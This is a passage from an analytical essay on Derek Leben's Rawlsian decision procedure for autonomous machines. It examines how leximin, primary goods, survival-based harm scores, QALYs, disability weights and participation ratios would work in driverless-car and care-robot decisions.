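| Action 2 | 33 and 48 | +21 and +14 | 1,089 and 2,304 | +945 and +1,148 |
| Action 3 | 28 and 59 | +16 and +25 | 784 and 3,481 | +640 and +2,325 |

On the original figures, action 2 wins by levels and action 3 wins by changes. When every figure is squared, action 2 wins both by levels, 1,089 to 784, and by changes, 945 to 640. The much milder change of raising every figure to the power 1.2 also reverses the choice by changes, with lowest gains of about 35.3 for action 2 and 34.8 for action 3.

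Leben's engine has to determine whether Ethan's rise from 12 to 28 is bigger than Sean's rise from 34 to 48. If extra goods matter most to people who have few of them, Ethan's rise is bigger, and the engine picks the right action by its own standard. Taking square roots, which shrinks gains near the top of the scale, also leaves action 3 ahead. But gains near the top aren't always less important. For example, a little more mobility might finally allow Sean to live alone.

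Leben's consent step can't show whether the original or the squared figures are right. In its simple version, the machine checks each person's order of preference by asking whether he prefers B to C and C to A. Ethan prefers action 2, then 3, then 1, and Sean prefers 3, then 2, then 1. Each would give the same answers under either set of figures, so their answers can't determine which action the machine should take.

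Questions about gambles would do better, because they would distinguish the original figures from the squared ones for each man. But they still wouldn't show how large Sean's unit is relative to Ethan's. Sean's figures could be doubled without contradicting either man's choices between gambles, but the gains would then be 21 and 28 under action 2, and 16 and 50 under action 3, so action 2 would win.

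Leben could avoid most of this by applying leximin to levels, but only if each action's outcome is known. His formula averages over possible results, so an even chance of 0 or 100 scores the same as a certain 50. Squaring the utilities preserves their order, but the gamble then averages 5,000 while the certain outcome scores 2,500. Even leximin over levels therefore needs a shared interval scale once the engine takes averages.

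His moral objection to taking health from one person to help others doesn't require all this information either. An engine could satisfy it by ruling out any action that makes someone worse off than before, then applying leximin to people's levels under the remaining actions. To check whether someone is worse off, it needs only her own ranking of the two states. This version gives the same answer as Leben about the healthy person who would fall from 90 to 30, and it picks action 2 in the case of Ethan and Sean. If every available action hurts somebody, as in a collision, it rules them all out, and the designer again needs a way to compare losses.

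### Whether everyone values primary goods equally

Leben answers the problem of comparison by claiming that everyone values primary goods equally, regardless of wealth or age. If he is right, the decision procedure can count the goods and ignore how people feel about them.

Suppose this is true in a strong sense, so that any two people with the same primary goods are equally well off. The engine could then rank everyone's levels of well-being in a single order. That still wouldn't be enough for Leben's rule, because the squared figures fit the premise as well as the originals do. Squaring treats the two men alike, since anyone with 12 units gets 144. The premise implies that a rise from 12 to 28 is worth as much to Ethan as it would be to Sean, but it doesn't settle whether that rise is a bigger gain in well-being than one from 34 to 48.

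Numerical utilities are easiest to justify for survival chances. If the only possible outcomes for a person are life and death, her utility on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is her chance of survival, so a fall of 0.1 counts the same wherever it starts. Comparing her fall with somebody else's then requires only the assumption that survival matters equally for both of them. Even if that isn't strictly true, it is an attractive rule for a car, because otherwise the car's decision would depend on whose life is going better. There is no similarly natural measure for Ethan's 12 units.

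Leben could stipulate that equal changes in the figures count equally. Utilitarians have done something similar by choosing scales on which equal gains in utility have equal moral importance. Sen remarks that few people will resist utilitarianism in this form, mainly because it has so little content. With such a stipulation, the figures would express a moral decision, which a designer would have to defend without claiming to have measured anything.

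In the chapter on the ethics engine, Leben retreats from the premise that primary goods have the same value for different people. He calls it overly simple and makes equal value a default that a person's stated preferences can override. A machine with no information about the people its decision affects needs some default, and an equal one is hard to improve on. But a person who overrides it reveals only how she ranks her own options, which doesn't let the machine compare the size of her loss with somebody else's.

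### Sen's objection

Sen argues that equal goods can leave people with very unequal lives, even if the goods are measured perfectly. He imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a person he calls a pleasure-wizard. To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 units of income to share, the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of her income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his. Maximising total utility gives him 20 and her 80, so he receives less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount. Leximin over utilities instead gives him 80 and her 20, which leaves each of them with a utility of about 4.5.

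Rawls's principle compares people by their primary goods, so the man's disability makes no difference to his share. An equal division gives each of them 50, and their utilities are about 3.5 and 7.1. Rawls has a good reason to ignore some differences in utility. He holds people responsible for their own aims, so someone who needs champagne and caviar to be content has no claim to a larger income. It is much harder to hold a man responsible for being unable to walk.

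Utility is also the wrong basis for his claim, because he may be naturally cheerful. Sen describes such a man, who can't get around but is no worse off in utility than anyone else, so leximin over utilities would give him nothing extra. In Sen's view, his claim rests on basic capabilities, the ability to do certain basic things such as moving about, getting enough nourishment and taking part in the life of the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes capabilities more broadly as people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value.

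The cheerful man is a problem for Leben's consent step too. If he sincerely tells the machine that he would hardly mind losing some mobility, it must record a smaller loss for him. Leximin over changes is then more likely to allow harm to him than to someone who complains, because his loss is less likely to be the largest.

Disability is the clearest case, but people's needs also vary with climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size, which affects how much food and clothing they need. Sen accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating the goods themselves as the advantage, when the advantage lies in what the goods do for people.

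This problem affects Leben less than Rawls, because some of the primary goods on Leben's list are capabilities. The list includes health, and its category of opportunity covers perception, movement and the ability to understand the world. Sen's disabled man would therefore count as having fewer primary goods than other people. But Leben's engine then subtracts what each person had before the action, so the man's disadvantage doesn't affect the result unless the action changes it.

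The same change in a good can also affect people differently. Suppose a maintenance robot closes the only lift in a building for a week, and two people live on the fourth floor. One takes the stairs, but the other uses a wheelchair and can't leave home. If the robot counts access to a lift as a good, it records the same loss for both. If it works out where each of them can still go, it gets the right answer, but then it is measuring what people can do with goods, as Sen recommends. Sen admits that combining different capabilities in one index is as hard as combining different goods.

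### Rawls's reply

Sen's lecture quotes Rawls's 1975 remark that hard cases can distract our moral perception by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that leaving disabilities out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Rawls gave a fuller reply in *Political Liberalism* (1993). His theory begins with citizens who all have at least the minimum capacities they need to cooperate in society over a complete life. He relies on fair equality of opportunity and the other principles of justice to deal with the effects of differences in talent and strength above that minimum. If illness or accident pushes someone below it, the legislature can provide medical care, since by that stage it knows how common such misfortunes are and what treatment costs. The aim is to restore her to full participation, so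 people with equal claims to health care may receive very different amounts of it.

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls added that he chose the primary goods by asking what people need as free and equal citizens, so the list already takes basic capabilities into account. This is a fair answer for a theory of institutions. Sen had assumed that each person gets a fixed bundle of goods, but Rawls's society can adjust what it provides once it knows who needs what.

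Leben can't easily use the answer. His engine acts in the middle of an accident or at a patient's bedside, so it can't correct the index later for the person it is about to affect. He also rejects the assumption about capacities. His theory covers young children, people with severe mental disabilities, and even animals, though it ranks animals below humans. Leben asks what each of them would choose if they were given rationality and placed in the original position. Many of the people a home care robot looks after will be below Rawls's minimum, and the same change in their surroundings can harm them far more than it harms the people a designer is likely to have tested the robot on.

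## Health as a number

Leben measures health by a person's chance of staying alive. He would extend the method he uses for car crashes to any harm with good records. With enough data on shootings and poisonings, including how many victims died, a machine could calculate whether being shot is worse for a person's health than being poisoned, whichever she would prefer. He thinks that question must have an objective answer.

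For driverless cars he turns this measure into the h-value, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the risk of fatal harm to one person in a collision. It depends on how fast the other object is approaching her, the angle of impact, her size, her age, and whether she is on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle. If the sensors can't determine her size or age, the car uses an average. Each person involved gets a separate h-value, so there is one if a car with one passenger might hit a wall and four if it might hit a car with three people inside.

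The h-value is conditional on a collision, and the car estimates the chance of a collision separately. The natural way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a cyclist has a 10 per cent chance of being hit and an h-value of 0.8, the product is 0.08, which is her chance of dying.

### Injuries that people survive

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, each of whom would have a 95 per cent chance of survival if hit. One would break a leg and recover in a few months. The other would injure her spine and never walk again. Both have an h-value of 0.05, so this measure gives no basis for choosing the broken leg. By the same measure, a chemical splash that blinds people but almost never kills them would count as less harmful than a stomach infection that kills one patient in 100 and leaves the rest well a week later.

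Leben knows that his scale has only one dimension, with death at the far end, and he is willing to consider replacing death with the most painful and debilitating survivable injury. He keeps survival as the measure because there are huge databases of fatal crashes. Using survival to stand in for health does little harm when one factor affects both, as when a faster impact from the same direction makes death and lasting disability more likely. It fails when the car has to compare different kinds of injury. In Leben's wider scheme, the spinal injury would also count as a loss of opportunity, because opportunity includes mobility, but his procedure for cars uses only the h-value.

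A chance of survival also has to cover a stated period. If a robot exposes a worker to asbestos, his chance of living through the next year hardly changes, though he may die 15 years earlier than he otherwise would. Over a long enough period, everybody's chance of survival is zero. Counting deaths within about a month is reasonable for a crash, but a care robot that chooses between treatments needs an estimate of how many years each one is likely to add.

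### Keeling's objection

In a 2018 reply to Leben, the philosopher Geoff Keeling raised a different problem, which he credited to Richard Pettigrew. Survival is a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one. If it isn't, the people in Leben's original position are choosing between gambles on a primary good rather than choosing how to distribute it.

This can reverse the decision. In the original case of the four pedestrians, Leben's rule has the car brake. Now suppose the car could predict with certainty that braking would kill the four pedestrians and swerving would kill the passenger. The worst-off person dies either way, so leximin breaks the tie as it does in the trolley case and has the car swerve. Keeling notes that with complete information leximin saves the greater number in cases like this. The decision changes because the car has more information, even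 though the value of each life is the same.

Leben could reply that a machine can't distribute outcomes it can't foresee. Chances also matter to people in their own right. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and the hospital gives it to one because he is the director's cousin, without holding a lottery, the other has a complaint even if she recovers. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, a chance of survival at least measures one person's prospects consistently.

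This is a convincing defence of using chances, but it makes Leben's caution harder to explain. His chooser behind the thick veil refuses to average over the people she might turn out to be, yet she averages over living and dying when she uses a survival probability to assess the worst-placed person's prospects. If she were equally cautious about both, the two actions would tie, because somebody might die under either. Leben can consistently say that the veil hides her identity but not the accident statistics. He still needs an argument for giving priority to the person with the worst prospects, since Rawls's argument was about what people would actually have.

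### A planner with a harm function

Engineers have built something close to the h-value. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk to every road user on each one. It picks the path with the best score, drives a short way along it, and repeats the process. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

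The harm to person A in a collision with B depends mainly on how sharply A's speed changes:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 50 km/h hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, her speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula converts the change into harm:

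H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from a United States database of police-reported crashes, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The harm, H, is the estimated probability of at least one injury of grade 3 or higher on a medical scale that runs from 1 (minor) to 6. A harm of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of a serious injury or worse.

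This improves on counting deaths because it also counts spinal injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and quality of life, and they decline to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. But their formula implies a judgement anyway, because it gives the same weight to everything from grade 3 upwards. A 30 per cent chance of a broken thigh bone that heals counts as much as a 30 per cent chance of death. The curve also flattens near the top, so once a serious injury is almost certain, a faster impact barely raises H, even though it may greatly raise the chance of death.

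The planner normally weighs risk against comfort and travel time. If no path is free of collisions and within a set limit on risk, it considers risk alone. The cost of risk has four parts:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between them
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, which is the part based on Rawls
- a deduction for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule

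The parts of the formula can favour different paths. Suppose one path carries a 1 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 0.9, and another carries a 20 per cent chance of hitting a driver, with a harm of 0.3. The risks are 0.009 and 0.06, so the path near the cyclist has the lower average and the smaller difference. The third part ignores probability and compares only the harms, so it favours the path near the driver. If nobody else is at risk, nobody is to blame and all the weights are equal, the totals are about 0.91 for the path near the cyclist and 0.39 for the path near the driver, so the car takes the second path, which has almost seven times the risk. The formula includes an exponent that can shrink the third part, but even an exponent of 10 would not change this choice.

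According to a later summary, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The example above suggests that they are right about the conflict, and that equal weights aren't a compromise when one quantity is usually far larger than the others.

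Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that counted only the risk to the car itself and a standard version that left risk out. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical version produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one and similar risks for the car. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

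The simulation can't show whether the harm scores are right, because the same formula calculates the harm in the simulated accidents. It also doesn't test Leben's rule against a utilitarian one, because the planner mixes the two. Leben had suggested comparing them over millions of simulated interactions, and predicted that the utilitarian rule would cause fewer collisions overall while his might cause fewer fatal ones.

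### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula to train a driving program that learns by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. A version trained with no penalty for risk imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users. Under the strictest limit on risk, the selfish version imposed 0.099 and the ethical version 0.071.

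About nine tenths of the reduction therefore came from paying attention to the car's own risk, presumably because a car that avoids being hit also hits fewer people. The ethical version exposed the car to less risk than the selfish one, 0.029 against 0.041, although the selfish version did slightly better under the loosest limit. Results varied widely between scenarios, and the spread for the 0.071 figure was as large as the figure itself. In training, Li and Okhrin also calculated risk using information that no real car has, the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually went on to take, with some random noise added.

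Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. A car may calculate that it has enough room to overtake through another driver's blind spot, but the other driver doesn't know this. Their planner also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do, and minimises the average of both kinds of risk. Across 683 simulated scenarios, the car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher than with a self-interested version, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. A version that minimised only other people's risks did worst overall.

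These planners have become better at distributing harm scores, but the scores still measure harm no more accurately, and none of them distinguishes a leg injury that will heal from one that won't. Li and Okhrin reused the 2022 formula unchanged, and Tolksdorf and colleagues based severity on collision energy, without any injury data.

### How health economists score illness

Health economists have worked on measuring the value of health numerically since the 1970s, because health services have to compare treatments that save lives with treatments that relieve pain. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year with an illness or disability usually falls between the two.

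Most studies begin with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which gives 3⁵, or 243, possible descriptions. A newer version with five levels has 3,125.

Somebody then has to decide how bad each described state is. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks a person to imagine living in the state for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says seven, the state scores 0.7. The standard gamble uses the same method that gave Bill's late arrival a score of 0.7, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst.

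The economist Paul Dolan (1997), in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States*, used time trade-off answers from about 3,000 members of the British public to estimate a score for all 243 descriptions. Suppose a crash leaves a pedestrian with some problems walking, some problems with her usual activities and moderate pain, but no trouble washing or dressing and no anxiety. Dolan's formula deducts 0.081 for having any problem at all, 0.069 for mobility, 0.036 for usual activities and 0.123 for pain:

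1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.691

If she would live another 40 years with or without the injury, it takes away about 12 QALYs. If her pain is extreme, the formula deducts 0.386 for it instead, and another 0.269 because at least one problem is at the worst level. Her score falls to 0.159, and she loses about 34 QALYs. An h-value of 0.1 would describe the crash risk equally well whether or not she faced any of these injuries.

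Scores depend on the method used and on who answers. Standard gambles usually give higher figures than time trade-offs, partly because many people are reluctant to accept any risk of death. *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* (Boyd et al., 1990) found that patients who had a colostomy gave life with one an average score of 0.92, while people without one gave it 0.80. Patients know more about the condition, but they have also adjusted to it. Sen's example of the cheerful disabled man shows why adjustment doesn't prove that a person has lost little.

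Differences between countries are larger still. On the three-level questionnaire, the worst possible description scores −0.594 in Britain and −0.109 in the United States, both below zero because many respondents thought that state worse than being dead. On the five-level version, it scores −0.025 in Japan, −0.285 in England and −0.573 in the United States. Cultural differences may explain some of this variation, but they can hardly explain why the American score is above Britain's on the first questionnaire and below England's on the second. Much of the variation must come from the choice of questions and statistical methods.

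### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health every country loses to each disease and injury. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, so higher numbers are worse. A person's DALYs are the years she loses by dying early plus her years of ill health, with each year of ill health multiplied by a disability weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state equivalent to death.

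Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury*, estimated weights for 220 conditions from surveys of about 30,000 people. The surveys covered Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and anyone could take part online. Interviewers read out brief descriptions of two people and asked which of them was healthier. The more evenly the answers split, the closer the two conditions probably are in severity, so a large set of these comparisons can be used to estimate the distances between conditions as well as their order.

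The comparisons alone don't show where death belongs on the scale, so the researchers asked some respondents to compare health programmes. For example, is it better to prevent 1,000 people from dying quickly or 2,000 from going blind? The researchers used the answers to many such questions to place the weights on the scale from 0 to 1.

The rankings from different countries were very similar, with Bangladesh the main exception, which suggests that people broadly agree about which conditions are worse. The sizes of the weights are much less certain. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 in the earliest version of the study and 0.195 in the 2010 version, which asked about health rather than how good a person's life was. Treated paralysis from the waist down had a weight of 0.047 in 2010. A revision for 2013, which reworded some descriptions and added surveys in Europe, raised it to 0.296, increasing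 the estimated loss for someone with 40 years left to live from about 2 years of healthy life to about 12.

### The objection from disability

The philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), argued that using QALYs to decide who gets treatment is unjust to people who are already badly off. Suppose a drug would cure two patients and give each of them another 20 years of life. One is otherwise in full health, and the other has a permanent disability that scores 0.7. Treating the first gains 20 QALYs and treating the second gains 14, so a hospital that maximizes QALYs would give its only dose to the first. Critics call this double jeopardy, because the second patient is already disabled and is then denied the drug because of the disability.

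Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995) that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would become disabled would want the health service to produce as much healthy life as possible, since this would give each of them the best prospects. This veil-of-ignorance argument resembles Harsanyi's, and Leben can't accept it because his thick veil rules out weighting outcomes by their probability. The argument also assumes that a disabled person's life is worth less to her than another person's is to him. Many disabled people deny this, and the colostomy figures suggest that they often have good grounds.

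If every disabled person's score were raised to 1, preventing or curing a spinal injury would count as no gain, because a year with the injury would be worth as much as a year without it. The difficulty arises because the same number measures both how much better it is to be able to walk and how important it is to save someone's life. To separate the two, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports a second measure alongside QALYs. This measure gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the person's health, and still scores improvements in health in the usual way.

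### The objection from age

QALYs also favour the young, who usually have more years left to gain. Harris thinks this is wrong too, because an old person who wants to go on living loses everything she has if she dies, just as a young one does. The economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, defended some preference for the young. He argued that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", roughly a normal span of healthy life, and that someone who has had it has a weaker claim than someone who hasn't.

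Williams's argument doesn't depend on maximising anything. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could accept it, because a person who dies at 20 is worse off over her whole life than one who dies at 80. But the argument doesn't support every preference for the young. The first Global Burden of Disease study gave more weight to a year lived at 25 than to a year lived in early childhood, partly because other people depend on young adults. That reason is a judgement about usefulness to society, and the researchers dropped the weighting in the 2010 version.

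### Rules in Britain and the United States

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. For many years it generally accepted treatments costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained, and in December 2025 the government announced a higher range of £25,000 to £35,000. Since 2022, NICE has multiplied QALY gains by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is especially severe. It measures severity by both the number and the share of remaining QALYs that patients lose, and uses whichever gives the greater weight. The 1.7 multiplier requires a loss of at least 18 QALYs or at least 95 per cent of those remaining, so an 85-year-old can qualify only through the share.

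The Equality Act 2010 doesn't prohibit QALYs, but as a public body NICE must consider how its decisions affect people protected from discrimination, including on grounds of disability and age. In 2007 the High Court enforced a similar duty under earlier laws. NICE had recommended dementia drugs according to patients' scores on a test of memory and language, without properly allowing for people with learning disabilities or limited English, for whom the same score could mean something different. The court required NICE to change its guidance.

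American law puts stricter limits on how public programmes use numerical values for health. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first plan for ranking treatments under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, because the plan relied on survey answers that might reflect prejudice about disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, which mainly covers older people, from using cost per quality-adjusted life year as a threshold for deciding what to cover. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare from relying, in drug price negotiations, on evidence that values extra life less for elderly, disabled or terminally ill people.

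In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule for organisations that receive its money, including most hospitals. The rule bars them from denying or limiting treatment by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. It doesn't mention QALYs by name, but a hospital would very probably break it if its robot rationed ventilators by QALYs and put a patient lower on the list because she used a wheelchair.

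These rules concern health care, not car collisions. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving addressed collisions in 2017 and rejected any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. This would exclude QALYs from the car's decision, and probably the age input of the h-value as well. That input favours older people, because a frail pedestrian is more likely to die and a rule based on the highest risk will protect her, whereas in a count of QALYs her age works against her.

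### Leben's calculation with QALYs

In a note, Leben suggests multiplying each person's chance of survival by her remaining QALYs. He says a 50 per cent chance of survival might not have the same value for a 90-year-old as for a five-year-old, and a self-interested person behind the veil might favour whoever has more QALYs left. In his example, A has a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 QALYs left, which gives a value of 15, and B has a 0.8 chance and 5 QALYs left, which gives a value of 4.

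He doesn't say what the car should do with these values. To find out, we can call his case action X and add an action Y that swaps the two chances. We also assume that A is 50, B is 80, and both have been in full health until now.

| | Action X (A, B) | Action Y (A, B) | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.5 | Neither: a tie |
| Expected QALYs left | 15, 4 | 24, 2.5 | X, which protects B |
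| Change from certain survival | −15, −1 | −6, −2.5 | Y, which protects A |
| Expected QALYs over a whole life | 65, 84 | 74, 82.5 | Y, which protects A |

If the car compares only survival chances, it tosses a coin. If it compares the QALYs each person can expect from now on, B is worse off under both actions, and the car protects her because she can then expect 4 QALYs rather than 2.5. Leben intended the opposite. His engine does protect A, because it counts changes and A stands to lose more. The car would also protect A if it counted whole lives, because A would have had less life than B.

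If the engine counts changes in QALYs, it would let B die for certain to spare A a 17 per cent risk of death, which Leben probably wouldn't accept. B can lose at most 5 QALYs, while A's expected loss is 5.1. The engine would make the same choice if there were a hundred people like B, because leximin depends on the largest single loss, and each of them would lose only 5. A utilitarian who added up QALYs would compare 5.1 with 500 and save the hundred. Leben's refinement therefore makes his rule harsher to the old and the sick than the utilitarianism he was trying to improve on. The engine would also let a hundred younger people die if their disabilities gave them similarly low scores.

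Using levels prevents this, but it can impose a large loss on one person for a small gain to another. Suppose the car can raise B's chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.8 only by lowering A's from 0.8 to 0.2. B gains half a QALY and A loses 18, but the car still does it because B's expected total is lower than A's either way.

Leben thinks QALYs are justifiable from the original position, but he expects public outrage and worries that they come close to weighing people by their social value, so he uses only survival chances. A car that does the same can't tell a broken leg from a spinal injury. A designer could score the injury without scoring the person by counting death as 1 for everyone, whatever their age or health, and a lasting injury by its disability weight. If two pedestrians each have a 5 per cent chance of death, the one whose leg would heal has an expected harm of about 0.05. The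 one who would never walk again has 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.296, or 0.33. The much lower weight from 2010 reduces her figure to 0.09, but the car still hits the first pedestrian.

Other choices would depend on which weight the designer used. If one path is certain to paralyse one person from the waist down, and the other has a 20 per cent risk of killing someone else, the expected harm of the second path is 0.2. The 2010 weight puts the harm of paralysis at 0.047, so the car would take the first path. The 2013 weight puts it at 0.296, so the car would take the second.

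## Opportunity as a number

Leben can use crash records as a starting point for measuring health. For opportunity, a word with several meanings, he lists conditions and suggests a way to measure them.

### Three senses of opportunity

In one sense, a person has an opportunity if nobody shuts her out. Leben uses the word this way when he says that the opportunity to apply for a job does not guarantee getting it. Two applicants have the same opportunity if the employer considers both, even if the better-qualified one is more likely to succeed. Opportunity in this sense hardly needs measuring, because the employer either considers an application or doesn't.

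Opportunity can also mean the abilities and surroundings a person needs to pursue ordinary aims. A woman who never learned to read may apply to be a proofreader, and the employer may consider her application carefully, but the job isn't open to her in any useful sense. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly distinguish formal doctrines, which concern the fairness of the contest at each decision, from substantive ones, which concern people's chances over a lifetime. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity is substantive, since it requires similar prospects for people with similar talents and motivation, whatever their family background. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) notes that he ranked it below the basic liberties, so a state may not improve opportunity by violating one of them. Leben can't use that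 ranking to protect freedom of movement, because he counts that freedom as a kind of opportunity.

In computer science, "equality of opportunity" often means something narrower. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as a condition on programs that predict things about people, such as whether they will repay a loan:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

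If 200 applicants in one group would repay and the program approves 160 of them, its approval rate among them is 80 per cent. To match that rate in a group where 50 would repay, it has to approve 40 of them. A stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that equalised odds amounts to a Rawlsian kind of equal opportunity only if we assume that people with the same true outcome have the same "effort-based utility", roughly what their efforts entitle them to. Under that assumption, a borrower who would repay from an inheritance and one who would repay by working nights are equally deserving.

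An approval rate describes how a program treats a group. The program either approves a particular applicant or turns her down, so this kind of opportunity isn't a quantity that a robot can give to or take from one person. Leben's engine needs a number for opportunity in the sense of abilities and surroundings.

### Leben's list of conditions

Leben divides these conditions into two columns and treats each entry on the right as an extension of the one on the left.

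| Capacities | Surroundings |
|---|---|
| Perception | Access to accurate information |
| Basic movement | Unrestricted mobility |
| The ability to prefer one thing to another | Essential material resources |
| Minimal understanding | Minimal environmental protection |

He also counts a basic education among the surroundings, though his table leaves it out. He directs his argument at libertarians who accept a right to one's physical capacities but not to the conditions for using them. If it is wrong to paralyse someone, he says, it is also wrong to lock her in a room, because both stop her from pursuing aims that anyone might have. Lying to her and leaving her without any source of evidence are wrong for a similar reason.

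The comparison works well for movement and perception. It is harder to see why clean air extends a person's understanding, or why material resources extend her ability to have preferences. But the list helps a designer notice losses that barely affect a person's chance of survival. A robot that locks a healthy man in a comfortable room for a month has hardly changed his risk of death, but what he has lost is on the list. The list doesn't show whether a month in the room is worse than a week without news.

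### Measuring opportunity by who takes part

To get amounts, Leben borrows a method that people use to look for discrimination. If women make up half the population and 1 per cent of a university's faculty, something is probably restricting their opportunities there. He proposes doing the same for blindness with a large and varied sample of activities, such as having a family, owning a home, getting a degree, going out with friends and having a career. The figure that comes out is a representation ratio:

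representation ratio = group's share of the people taking part ÷ group's share of the population

In the book's made-up example, blind people are 0.01 per cent of the population and 0.001 per cent of the sample. They take part a tenth as often as expected from their share of the population, so the shortfall is 90 per cent. The book says that blindness restricts opportunity by 10 per cent, which mistakes the share of opportunity that remains for the share that is lost. A decision engine that used the book's figure would blind one person to spare another a condition that restricted her opportunities by 20 per cent.

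Leben then supposes that 30 per cent of people lack a basic education "but only 3 percent of them show up in our sample", and concludes that this restricts opportunity as much as blindness does. The conclusion follows if people without a basic education make up 3 per cent of the sample, since 3 ÷ 30 is also 0.1. But the literal meaning of the quoted words is that 3 per cent of people without a basic education take part. To tell whether that is a shortfall, we need to know what share of the whole population takes part. If that share is also 3 per cent, the ratio is 1 and there is no shortfall.

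Even on the reading that Leben needs, the two conditions aren't quite equally restrictive. The ratio compares a group with the whole population, which includes the group itself. People with an education are 70 per cent of the population and 97 per cent of the sample, so their ratio is about 1.39, and the uneducated take part at 0.1 ÷ 1.39, or about 7 per cent, of their rate. Blind people in the other example take part at 10 per cent of the rate of sighted people, because they are too small a group to affect the total much. For large groups, the ratio can differ widely from the relative rate. If women are half the population and a quarter of a profession, their ratio is 0.5, but they enter it at a third of the rate of men. Comparing a group with everyone outside it solves this problem.

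### What the ratio picks up

The choice of activities is harder to fix. Suppose the ratios for blind people are 0.9 for having a family, 0.7 for owning a home, 0.5 for a degree, 0.8 for going out with friends and 0.4 for having a career. The average is 0.66, a shortfall of 34 per cent. If we replace the single entry for careers with Leben's examples of lawyer (0.5), juggler (0.1), dancer (0.1) and barista (0.2), the average falls to about 0.48 and the shortfall rises to about 53 per cent, although nobody's life has changed. A designer could instead pool everyone who takes part in any activity, which is closer to Leben's wording, but the most common activities would determine nearly the whole result and jugglers would hardly affect it.

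Low participation can also reflect what people want. Leben remarks elsewhere that ice fishing may be more popular among Norwegians than Italians, and low participation among Italians isn't evidence that anyone is preventing them from doing it. A large sample of activities should even out tastes like this one, but not a preference that shapes a whole life. Nuns rarely marry, own homes or pursue ordinary careers, so their ratio would be very low, though most of them chose the convent freely.

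Subtracting every difference in preference from a gap in participation can understate the loss of opportunity, because that loss can shape what people prefer. A blind student who expects all the law schools to reject her may decide that she never wanted to be a lawyer, and her lack of interest is then part of the harm. High participation can also be misleading. A man who works 60 hours a week because he would otherwise lose his home counts as a full participant in work, but he has little opportunity to do anything else.

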